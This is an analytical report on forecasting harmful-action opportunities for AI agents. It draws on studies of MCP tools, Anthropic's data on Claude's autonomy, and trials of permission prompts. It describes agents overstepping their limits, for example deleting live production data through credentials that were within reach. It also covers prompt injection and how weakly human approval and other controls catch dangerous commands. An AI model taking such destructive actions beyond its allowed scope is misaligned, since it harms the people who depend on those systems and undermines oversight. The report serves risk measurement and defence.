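# Forecasting growth in harmful-action opportunities as AI agents get wider permissions and longer tasks

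## How agent risk divides into opportunities and behaviour

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. A person states a goal, usually in ordinary language. The model plans a step, takes it with a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and plans the next step. Companies use agents to write software, do research and answer customers. An ordinary chatbot only produces text, which a person decides how to use, but an agent takes actions itself, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone has seen them.

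How much serious harm agents do depends partly on how they behave and partly on how often they have the opportunity to cause it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this division to the extreme case of AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. Such systems would need the capabilities to escape control and a propensity to use them harmfully, and people would have to deploy them where they have, or can get, the access and opportunity to cause harm. The division also applies to smaller, more frequent harms, such as a deleted database, where it is easier to quantify. Training can improve an agent's behaviour, but opportunities grow for commercial reasons, because agents are more useful when they have more tasks, longer tasks and wider permissions.

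### A bug fix with the live database in reach

An engineer at an online shop might ask an agent to fix a bug that shows customers the wrong delivery date. The agent searches the code, opens some files, runs the tests, changes a function and runs the tests again. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and a job of this size might take fifty.

The agent's permissions are the tools, data, accounts and credentials that it may use. In this case they go further than the job requires, because a configuration file in the project holds the password to the live database of the shop's real orders, and nothing prevents the agent from using it. This password is a production credential, which means it lets an agent change live systems that customers or the public depend on.

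In most of the fifty calls, the agent could not do serious harm. But suppose the tests keep failing because one table holds records in an old format. Deleting and rebuilding the table would make the tests pass. This would be harmless on a practice copy but would erase customers' orders on the live database. This moment is an opportunity, a point in the task at which a seriously harmful action is within the agent's reach. The agent may well avoid the harm by asking the engineer or working on a copy. If it takes the harmful action, the result is an incident. The agent's propensity is the probability that it takes that action, given the opportunity.

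Propensity is different from capability, a distinction that also appears in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Any agent that can write database commands has the capability to delete a table, whatever its task. Propensity concerns whether it would do so under the conditions of a particular task.

The shop could have removed the opportunity without changing the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the capabilities its current task needs. One of its examples is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which by default has no network access and can edit files only in its active workspace. An agent with these limits, and with no password in the project, could not delete an order even if it had the same propensity as the shop's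 agent.

What counts as an opportunity is partly a matter of convention. One analyst might count every call the agent makes while it can reach the password. Another might count only the moments when deleting something would help with the task. The broader count gives more opportunities and a lower propensity than the narrower one. Both give the same number of incidents, provided that the opportunities and the propensity come from the same count. A forecaster who takes opportunities from one study and propensity from another can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

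### The product

Multiplying the pieces together gives the basic formula:

> expected incidents = tasks × tool calls per task × share of calls that are opportunities × propensity

Multiplying the number of tasks by the calls per task and the share of calls that were opportunities gives the number of opportunities. Multiplying that by the propensity, the fraction of opportunities that went wrong, gives the number of incidents. For past data, the formula is true by definition. A forecast made with it can be wrong because it relies on a value nobody has measured yet, and the most convenient substitute is last year's propensity.

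An expected number is an average, and for rare events people often want to know the chance of having any incident at all. Suppose that there are M opportunities in a month and that each goes wrong with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that every one of them goes right is (1 − p)^M. For small p this is very nearly exp(−pM), and pM is the expected number of incidents. So:

> chance of at least one incident = 1 − exp(−expected incidents)

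*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single agent that takes T steps with a chance h of a harmful action at each. The chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − (1 − h)^T. The paper also claims that, when h is small, doubling the number of steps more than doubles this chance, but under the formula the chance less than doubles. With h at one in a thousand, it is 9.5% over 100 steps and 18.1% over 200. Longer tasks on their own therefore raise the risk roughly in proportion to their length. Any steeper rise has to come from a change in h, which depends on how often opportunities come up and how the agent behaves when they do.

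The probability of harm also depends on the length of the period considered. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) treats this as a difficulty for European law, which defines risk partly by probability. Harm from a particular interaction can be very unlikely, while harm from at least one interaction during a year is much more likely, because that probability accumulates across all the system's users and the whole year.

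### Twenty-four times the opportunities

This table uses invented numbers for a company that runs agents on jobs like the bug fix, first at a modest scale and then after a period of growth. The starting share of 0.8% comes from the proportion of irreversible actions in Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models.

| | At first | After growth | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 |
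| Tool calls per task | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| Share of calls that are opportunities | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2 |
| Opportunities a month | 4,000 | 96,000 | 24 |
| Propensity | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Expected incidents a month | 0.04 | 0.96 | 24 |
| Chance of at least one incident in a month | about 4% | about 62% | about 16 |

The agent behaves no worse than before, but the growth in opportunities means the company can expect an incident about once a month instead of once every two years. The chance of at least one incident in a year rises from 38% to near certainty. To return to 0.04 expected incidents a month through better behaviour alone, the developer would have to reduce the agent's propensity to 1 in 2.4 million.

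The increase looks much smaller to someone who hands over a single task. The chance that the task ends in an incident rises eightfold, from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 31,250. The remaining factor of three comes from growth in the number of tasks.

The 62% chance of a month with at least one incident assumes that incidents are independent, but the expected 0.96 incidents a month does not, because expected numbers add up whether or not events are connected. Agents that run on the same model may all mishandle the same unusual situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of such correlated failures in agents that share a model or tools, though it acknowledges that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. In an extreme case, incidents come only in bursts of 24, perhaps because an update to a shared tool misleads every agent that calls it. An expected 0.96 incidents a month then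 means 0.04 bursts a month. The chance of a month with any incident falls back to about 4%, but such a month brings 24 of them. A company in this position could go two years without an incident and conclude that the forecast was far too high.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) also assumed independence when estimating how often language models fail when given the same prompt many times. Broadwater called this a practical approximation and warned that estimates of uncertainty may be too optimistic if outputs are correlated.

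### Growth rates add

The factors multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose that the number of tasks doubles every 6 months, calls per task every 12 months and the share of opportunities every 24 months. The number of opportunities then grows at a rate of 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 7/24 doublings per month. It doubles every 24/7 months, or about 3.4 months, which is faster than any of the three factors. After a year there are about 11 times as many opportunities, and the 24-fold increase in the table takes less than 16 months.

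Slow factors are easy to overlook because a share that doubles every two years changes little from one quarter to the next. But leaving out that growth lowers the forecast for opportunities to a doubling every 4 months, or an eightfold increase in a year. A company that tracks only its volume of use, which doubles every 6 months, expects a fourfold increase.

Falling propensity subtracts from the same sum. If better training halved propensity every year, expected incidents would still double every 4.8 months. Propensity would have to halve every 3.4 months to keep expected incidents level.

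Measurements are needed to judge how realistic such rates are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the length of software tasks that agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend describes what agents can do, and calls per task in actual use may grow at a different rate, because a more capable agent may need fewer calls for the same job and people may keep giving it small ones.

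### What a clean record can show

The propensity of 1 in 100,000 in the invented example is an assumption, and such a figure is hard to establish. Surgeons faced the same difficulty before AI developers did, when they reported series of operations without a single death or complication. For such cases, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb that it credits to Hanley, now known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

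The rule comes from the probability of seeing no events in n cases, which is (1 − p)^n if each case has probability p of an event. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 scenarios, each with a real opportunity for harm, and the agent behaves well in all of them. The rule puts the upper bound on propensity at 0.3%. With 4,000 opportunities a month, the test result is compatible with up to 12 incidents a month. With 96,000 opportunities, it is compatible with up to 288. To keep the upper bound at 12 incidents a month, the company would have to run 24 times as many tests.

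To show that an agent's propensity is at most 1 in 100,000, the company would need to observe 300,000 opportunities without an incident, which would take more than six years at its original scale. An agent whose true propensity is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of passing this test, so in practice the company could confirm the bound only for an agent that is considerably safer.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) worked out what follows for safety tests of AI models. The results are encouraging for common harms. If the feared harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to keep the risk of wrongly certifying the model as safe below 5%. For rare harms, the feared rate must be above roughly 1.4 in 100,000 for a clean run of 100,000 prompts to at least double the odds that the model has half that rate rather than the full rate.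 The propensity in the invented example is just below this threshold.

Kaur's limit applies to prompts that elicit harm only as often as the rare harm itself occurs. A test that nearly always provokes harm from an unsafe model and seldom from a safe one can show in a few trials whether a model is unsafe, but only if the tester knows what to provoke. The rule of three also requires independent trials that resemble real use, and 1,000 small variations on the bug fix are closer to one independent trial than to 1,000.

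### Where safeguards enter

So far every harmful action that the agent attempts has gone through. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, proposed a Bayesian framework for the case in which something may stop it:

> expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails in a given decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure turns into harm at a level of automation A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Srivastava and Sah score how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for a person to override it and how slowly anyone notices a failure, and they set A to the highest of the three scores. They reason that a single weak point is enough to let harm through. They also show that P(H | F, A) equals the probability that a failed output takes effect, provided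 that harm occurs when, and only when, one does. A company can measure that probability from its own approval steps and stop buttons.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender whose model makes 1,000 credit decisions a month and fails in 3% of them. With almost no human review, 85% of the failures go through, causing 25.5 incidents a month. If reviewers catch 85% of the failures, there are 4.5 incidents a month. At $50,000 an incident, the expected monthly loss falls from $1,275,000 to $225,000, even though the model's failure rate is unchanged. The figures are stylised, and Srivastava and Sah leave empirical tests to later work.

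They also apply the framework to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software deployment. From that loss they derive a failure probability of 98% per deployment. This estimate deserves little weight because it assumes a maximum exposure of $500 million and treats the loss on one disastrous day as the average loss over many deployments. The case does show how quickly a failure can spread when nobody is in a position to stop it.

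For agents, it helps to split P(F) further into the chance that a call is an opportunity and the chance that the agent then attempts the harmful action. A safeguard, meaning anything outside the model that blocks, reviews or reverses an action, can affect different parts of the multiplied risk estimate. Taking the live password out of the project lowers the share of calls that are opportunities. An approval step leaves the opportunity in place but adds a fifth factor, the fraction of harmful attempts that get through. A backup makes each incident less severe but doesn't prevent any.

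If the company in the table added an approval step that caught 85% of harmful attempts, its expected incidents after growth would drop from 0.96 to 0.144 a month, and the chance of at least one from 62% to 13%. To cancel the growth, the step would have to catch 23 of every 24 attempts. At one minute per opportunity, the reviewers' work would also grow from 67 hours a month for 4,000 opportunities to 1,600 hours for 96,000, or about ten full-time jobs. Casper and colleagues recommend approval for irreversible and high-stakes actions, designed to guard against overload and people's habit of trusting automated output. A catch rate measured at the smaller volume may therefore not hold at the larger one.

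### Can propensity stay fixed?

Srivastava and Sah rely on an assumption similar to the one behind the table, that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. They give reasons it could be false. Companies may test highly automated systems more thoroughly, which would make failures rarer. But automated systems may also handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases, and at Knight Capital the high level of automation may itself have discouraged testing before the deployment.

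An agent's average propensity to act badly can change even when the model stays the same, because the mix of opportunities changes. The table assumes the same propensity for the 92,000 additional opportunities as for the first 4,000. The propensity may differ, since the new opportunities come from longer tasks, wider permissions and less familiar systems. OpenAI's experience with a long-running model suggests that task length alone can affect behaviour. If the agent were five times as likely to act badly in the new opportunities as in the old, the company could expect 4.6 incidents a month instead of 0.96. If the agent were more careful where the stakes are higher, the forecast of 0.96 would be too high.

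*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that propensity depends on the conditions of deployment, so past evaluations can become outdated in open environments, where an agent may meet any number of unfamiliar counterparties. How far this undermines the product of propensity and the other factors depends on the size and direction of the change. Only cases can show this, and so whether it is reasonable to hold propensity fixed while the other factors grow.

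## What agents can reach: the study of 177,000 tools

An agent can do only what its tools allow, so counting the tools that people publish and install is one way to estimate how opportunities for harmful actions are growing. The dominant open standard for such tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each outside system. With MCP, anyone can publish a small program called a server, which offers a set of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. The application that runs the agent fetches these details and passes them to the model. When the model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the application sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

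The online shop could run a server with one tool that looks up an order and another that changes its delivery date. Any agent that supports MCP could then use both.

### How the study counted tools and their use

For *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Stein (2026) collected public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools came mainly from GitHub, a code-hosting site, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein began with 73,338 candidates, removed duplicates and servers that no GitHub user had starred, and had a language model check the rest. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

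Publication shows only that a tool exists. To approximate use, Stein added monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, the standard sites for installing JavaScript and Python packages. Counts were available for 3,854 of the servers, which together provide 42,498 tools.

The language model also sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent. Human experts who independently labelled samples agreed with the model 81% of the time. A second label separates narrow-purpose tools, which work in a constrained setting such as one company's service, from general-purpose tools, which give access to the whole web or a whole computer. The experts agreed with the model on this label only 72% of the time.

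| Type | Narrow-purpose example | General-purpose example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | Check any website for accessibility | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Control a computer with mouse clicks | 36.0% | 64.8% |

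Stein scored stakes by occupation. The model matched each tool to a work task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and so to a job. Workers surveyed for O*NET report what effect their decisions usually have on other people or on their employer's reputation and finances, and O*NET converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. Stein treated scores from 50 to 75 as medium stakes and scores above 75 as high stakes.

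A job's score can be too high or too low for a tool used in that job. Stein found medical tools that process images but cannot authorise a prescription. A tool that runs database commands would probably get a medium score because it supports systems administrators, but a single command could erase all the shop's orders.

### From reading to acting

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, which account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, the share rose from 21% to 71%. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short summary of the study, gives the starting share for all downloads as 24% rather than 27%.

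Tools for particular software packages drove the first part of the rise. Later growth came increasingly from general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for web browsing. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads were of servers with some ability to act.

Stein calculated these percentages by counting each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, which is a strong simplification. A server with one tool for reading and nine for writing therefore counts as 90% action, even if agents only use it to read. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, so the trend reflects changes in which servers people installed, and a few popular servers can change it substantially. Thirteen servers account for 79% of npm downloads, and Stein acknowledges that misclassifying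 a few of them could affect the results. This concentration also makes the bursts of connected incidents described earlier more plausible.

Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes jobs. The main exception is finance, where high-stakes occupations have more action tools than the fitted pattern predicts. This comparison is weak because the pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

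The growth in payment tools is clearer. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. Payment servers grew 34-fold, but public MCP tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same months, so payments did not clearly become a larger part of what agents can do.

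AI now also helps produce the tools. Stein looked for traces of coding agents in each server's first month of development, such as configuration files or an agent credited as co-author. The share of new servers with such traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A single trace was enough for a server to count, so the figure does not measure how much of the work the AI did. The rise does suggest that the supply of tools depends less and less on how many programmers have time to write them.

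### Why the action share cannot keep growing

In the formula for expected incidents, a shift from reading to acting raises the share of calls that are opportunities. If downloads reflect calls and the average action is as dangerous as before, the shift multiplied that share by 65/27, or about 2.4, in 15 months. That is a rate of doubling about every 12 months, twice as fast as in the invented example.

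This growth cannot last, because even if every tool people installed were an action tool, the share would rise only from 65% to 100%, a factor of about 1.5. At its earlier pace, the share would have reached 100% in the autumn of 2026.

Download volume has no ceiling comparable to the action share's limit of 100%. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a 175-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings. The shift towards action added at most 1.3 doublings. A forecaster who extrapolated only the action share would have missed most of the past growth and relied on the factor that was close to its limit.

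The fraction of actions that could do serious harm can also keep rising. Multiplying it by the share of calls that are actions gives the share of calls that are opportunities. At the start of the invented example, 65% of calls are actions and 0.8% are opportunities, so about 1.2% of actions are opportunities. That fraction could double six times and still be below 100%. It would rise if agents moved from editing drafts to paying invoices, even if the share of calls that are actions stayed the same.

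### Tools without a fixed list of hazards

A tool that sends cryptocurrency has an obvious hazard, and a company can cap the amount or require approval for each transfer. Nobody can list a browser's hazards in the same way, because the effect of a click depends on the page. The same tool can close a cookie notice, place an order or delete an account. The browser can also do more whenever someone logs the agent in to another site, without any change to the tool. The effects of a command line also depend on where it is used. A command that clears out temporary files can erase customer records if it runs in the wrong place.

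Stein points out that reliance on general-purpose tools makes permissions harder to manage. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code lets users allow or block specific tools in a settings file, but it requires review before potentially risky general-purpose calls, such as fetching data from a website. The more agents rely on general-purpose tools, the more calls people have to review. Stein suggests permissions that depend on the context of a call, and human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers.

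Forecasting gets harder for the same reason. A browser counts as one tool in a catalogue whether agents use it to read the news or to move money. To find out how often it creates an opportunity for harm, someone has to examine real tool calls, as Anthropic did when it scored their risk.

General-purpose tools may also change propensity. Stein notes that an agent with access to the open web is more likely to encounter prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in a page or file to manipulate the agent. A browser can therefore both add opportunities for harmful action and make the agent more likely to take them. A developer who measured propensity with narrow tools would then underestimate it for the same model with a browser.

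### From downloads to opportunities

One installation may lead to no calls or to thousands. An engineer who sets up a server on each new virtual machine adds to the count every time, while a company that installs from its own stored copy adds nothing. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what they run routinely in production.

Agents reach hosted servers over the internet, without a download. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) compared two complete sweeps of the official MCP registry. Between 14 July and 22 August 2026, the share of servers that were only hosted rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, overtaking the share that users could only install locally. Download counts therefore miss a growing part of what agents use. Afsar also tried to start 400 randomly chosen local servers. Some needed credentials, but 37.5%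 simply failed to start, so counts of published tools overstate what agents can use.

The mix of actual calls can also change within a single task. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that in several set-ups on benchmark tasks, the share of calls that execute or write rose from roughly 20–40% in the first quarter of a task to 80–100% in the last. Some models showed a much flatter pattern. The categories are also crude, because every command-line call counts as execution, even one that only reads a file. Still, an agent whose tools stay the same may act far more at the end of a task than at the beginning, and installation counts cannot capture this.

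Stein's data contains no private company tools, so Stein describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The omission probably matters most for assessing the stakes of agents' actions, because a company's internal tools are the most likely to reach its live systems.

Most actions are not opportunities for harm. Editing a practice copy of the shop's database is an action, but such an edit becomes dangerous only when the agent has production credentials, as in the cases where agents deleted live data.

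*The State of MCP Security* (2026), a survey by the software vendor PolicyLayer, classified the tools on 2,031 working servers and found that 42% of the servers offered at least one tool that destroys data or executes commands. It puts the chance that a set of five servers includes such a tool at 94%, close to the 93% expected if the servers were picked independently at random (1 − 0.58^5). However, people do not pick servers at random, and a tool that executes commands is harmless in a sealed-off environment.

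If an agent attempts a dangerous call, the application running it can still hold the call for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 such applications on GitHub. Only 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool from running until a person approves it, although 90.8% kept some record of what happened. Developers who wanted to require approval only for dangerous tools would often lack the information to identify them. In Afsar's sample, 58.8% of tools had none of the optional labels that indicate whether a tool is, for example, read-only or destructive.

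### Tool use later in 2026

Data from after February 2026 show that volume kept growing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the most direct figure, which is based on calls rather than downloads. ChatGPT users generated 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, equivalent to doubling about once a month. This figure covers only one platform, and the foundation gives only the multiple, so a small number of calls in January may explain part of the increase.

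Calls to the MCP server of Neon, a database company, have grown by about 14% a week since August, according to *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026). At that rate they double about every five weeks.

Downloads of the software development kits used to build MCP servers and applications have grown more slowly. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) put them at more than 97 million a month in December 2025. They had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the company gave a figure of more than 700 million in November. Downloads thus doubled about every four months. A forecast based on them would predict an eightfold increase over a year, while one based on a monthly doubling of calls would predict a factor of about 4,000. Growth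 rates from one platform's early months are therefore a poor guide to the long run.

*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) counted new MCP-related repositories on GitHub, which peaked at 4,026 in March 2026. It attributes the later decline mainly to its filters, because recent projects had not yet had time to gather enough stars, contributors or changes to qualify. The number of new projects may nonetheless be levelling off, but even a real decline would not limit the number of tool calls, since agents can use existing tools more often.

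In a newer census, *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of public servers. Of the tools they could categorise, they classed only 15% as software development, against Stein's 67%. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because Stein's category includes all IT work, whereas Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, the web and artificial intelligence. Their total does not show a sevenfold increase since February, because they drew on 17 marketplaces and read tools from code rather than from project descriptions. The census does show that developers have built tools for finance, healthcare and many other fields. If agents come to use those tools widely, the stakes of an average action could rise even after the action share has stopped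 growing.

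## How freely agents act: Anthropic's study of Claude in use

The risk from an agent's tools depends on how long people let it work alone and how closely they check its actions. The most detailed evidence on both comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people used the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026.

### Whole sessions and single tool calls

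One of Anthropic's two sources was Claude Code, its own coding agent. Anthropic could follow sessions from start to finish and see how long the agent worked before stopping, when users interrupted it, and how habits differed between new and experienced users. Nearly all of this work is software development, where a person can test the result before releasing it, so the habits may not carry over to law or medicine.

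The other source was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. It covers thousands of customers, though software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls. Anthropic could read the context of each call but could not link calls into sessions. It could judge a single refund, for example, but not see how the refund fitted into a longer series of actions or whether someone at the customer's company reviewed it later. Agents that make hundreds of small edits also count for more in the sample than agents that finish a job in three calls.

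For privacy reasons, Claude did the classifying. In Anthropic's checks, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement in a call, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

### Longer turns at the extreme

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before finishing, asking a question or being stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed during the study, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January.

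A 45-minute turn is sixty times as long as the median turn. If the agent makes tool calls at the same rate in both, it makes sixty times as many in the longer turn without new instructions.

Independent figures from spring 2026 show a similar pattern with a longer tail. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code records collected by a software analytics company, found a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. These times include idle gaps, so turn length is only a rough guide to how much an agent does. In one run of more than three hours, for example, the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

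### What models can do and what users allow

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long a person would need, and the model may work much faster.

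The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which is a better argument that capability alone did not set their length. If it had, each new model should have caused a jump. Jellyfish Research did later see something like a jump with Opus 4.7, when the 99.9th percentile of turn length passed 150 minutes during early adoption. It then settled near 90 minutes, within the range of 70 to 100 that Jellyfish had found for Opus 4.6.

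Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models may explain part of both changes, so the changes are weak evidence that the earlier models could already have worked with less help.

If the overhang is real, opportunities for harm can grow without a new model, because users come to trust the one they have. A developer that tests its models only before release would miss this growth.

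### Eight thousand irreversible actions per million calls

In the API sample, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible (Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer).

At 0.8%, irreversible actions make up 8,000 of every million calls. If they lacked human involvement as often as other calls did, 27% of them, or 2,160, would have no human involved. Based on the published percentages, the actual number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000, because Anthropic does not report how often irreversible actions had a human involved.

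The 0.8% is only a proxy for the share of calls that are opportunities, and the true share could be higher or lower. It counts irreversible actions that agents took, most of which were presumably what the user wanted and could not have done serious harm. It leaves out harmful actions that agents could have taken but didn't. For example, when the online shop's agent reads a table with the live password, the call isn't counted because it is reversible, even though the agent could have deleted the table.

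Averages are even less informative about the worst cases. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and Anthropic averaged the scores within clusters of similar actions. One cluster, deploying bug fixes to production web applications, averaged 3.6. It could include both a corrected spelling mistake and a change that stops a shop from taking payments. If the scores of ten calls in a million rose from 2 to 10, the overall average would rise by only 0.00008.

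Some dangerous actions may not appear in the results. An action that occurs once in a million calls would turn up about once in a sample of this size, and Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few calls or customers. But at a billion calls a month, the same action would happen about a thousand times. The risky actions that do appear may also be misleading, because Anthropic believes many of its riskiest clusters, such as attempts to steal data, were security tests.

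### From approving each step to interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. In the API sample, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

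Anthropic thinks these figures reflect a change in how people supervise agents. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can watch and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. An agent that pauses more on hard tasks may be less prone to cause harm on them. But only 11% of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

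The figures also fit a more worrying interpretation, that people review less of the agent's work on harder tasks. No human was involved in 13% of calls on the simplest tasks and 33% on complex ones. Interruptions can make up for this only if the user notices the problem in time. A user can stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a table may finish in a second. The five common reasons for interruption that Anthropic lists account for 68% of cases. The most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections, and none of the five was specifically about preventing a dangerous action.

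Users who interrupt more turns may not be watching each action more closely, because their turns may contain more actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about twelve. Anthropic judged expertise from the conversation, so its experts are not the same group as its long-time users. But if new users' prompts lead to about as many actions as novices' prompts, and experienced users' to about as many as experts', then new users interrupted about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133.

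Developers' accounts contain evidence for both interpretations. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, as Anthropic's interpretation suggests. But 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, and only 20% said they logged or audited what agents did. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to review actions less closely before approving them, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others did for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were not a representative sample and described their own behaviour, so the percentages are less informative than the lack of any sign that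 people compensate for autonomy with other checks.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervision gets worse with use. They draw on Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the skills and follow the details they would need to take over. On this view, users who have switched to watching may gradually lose the ability to tell when to interrupt.

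### How much protection approval gave

Later data from Anthropic suggest that step-by-step approval was already a weak safeguard. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% by August 2026. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they review more carefully when they have a real decision to make.

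Anthropic also tested approval directly, with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People may be more careful with their own code than with a test project, and Anthropic ran the trial to support a product change. Still, manual approval would be strong protection only if the true refusal rate were far higher.

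How much the rise in auto-approval adds to risk depends on how many harmful attempts approval catches. Suppose it catches 85%, as in the invented example of the company with growing agent use, and that attempts are equally common in all sessions. When the share of sessions with auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, the fraction of harmful attempts that get through rises from 32% to 49%. If approval catches only 13.6%, the fraction rises only from 89% to 92%, because users who stop approving each step had little protection to lose.

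In the same trial, Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with an automated check, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Many users had already bypassed some or all permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

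### More users and more work per user

The number of Claude Code users doubled between early January and mid-February 2026. If each user's habits stayed the same, the number of irreversible actions would also have doubled, with no change in their 0.8% share or in any other average.

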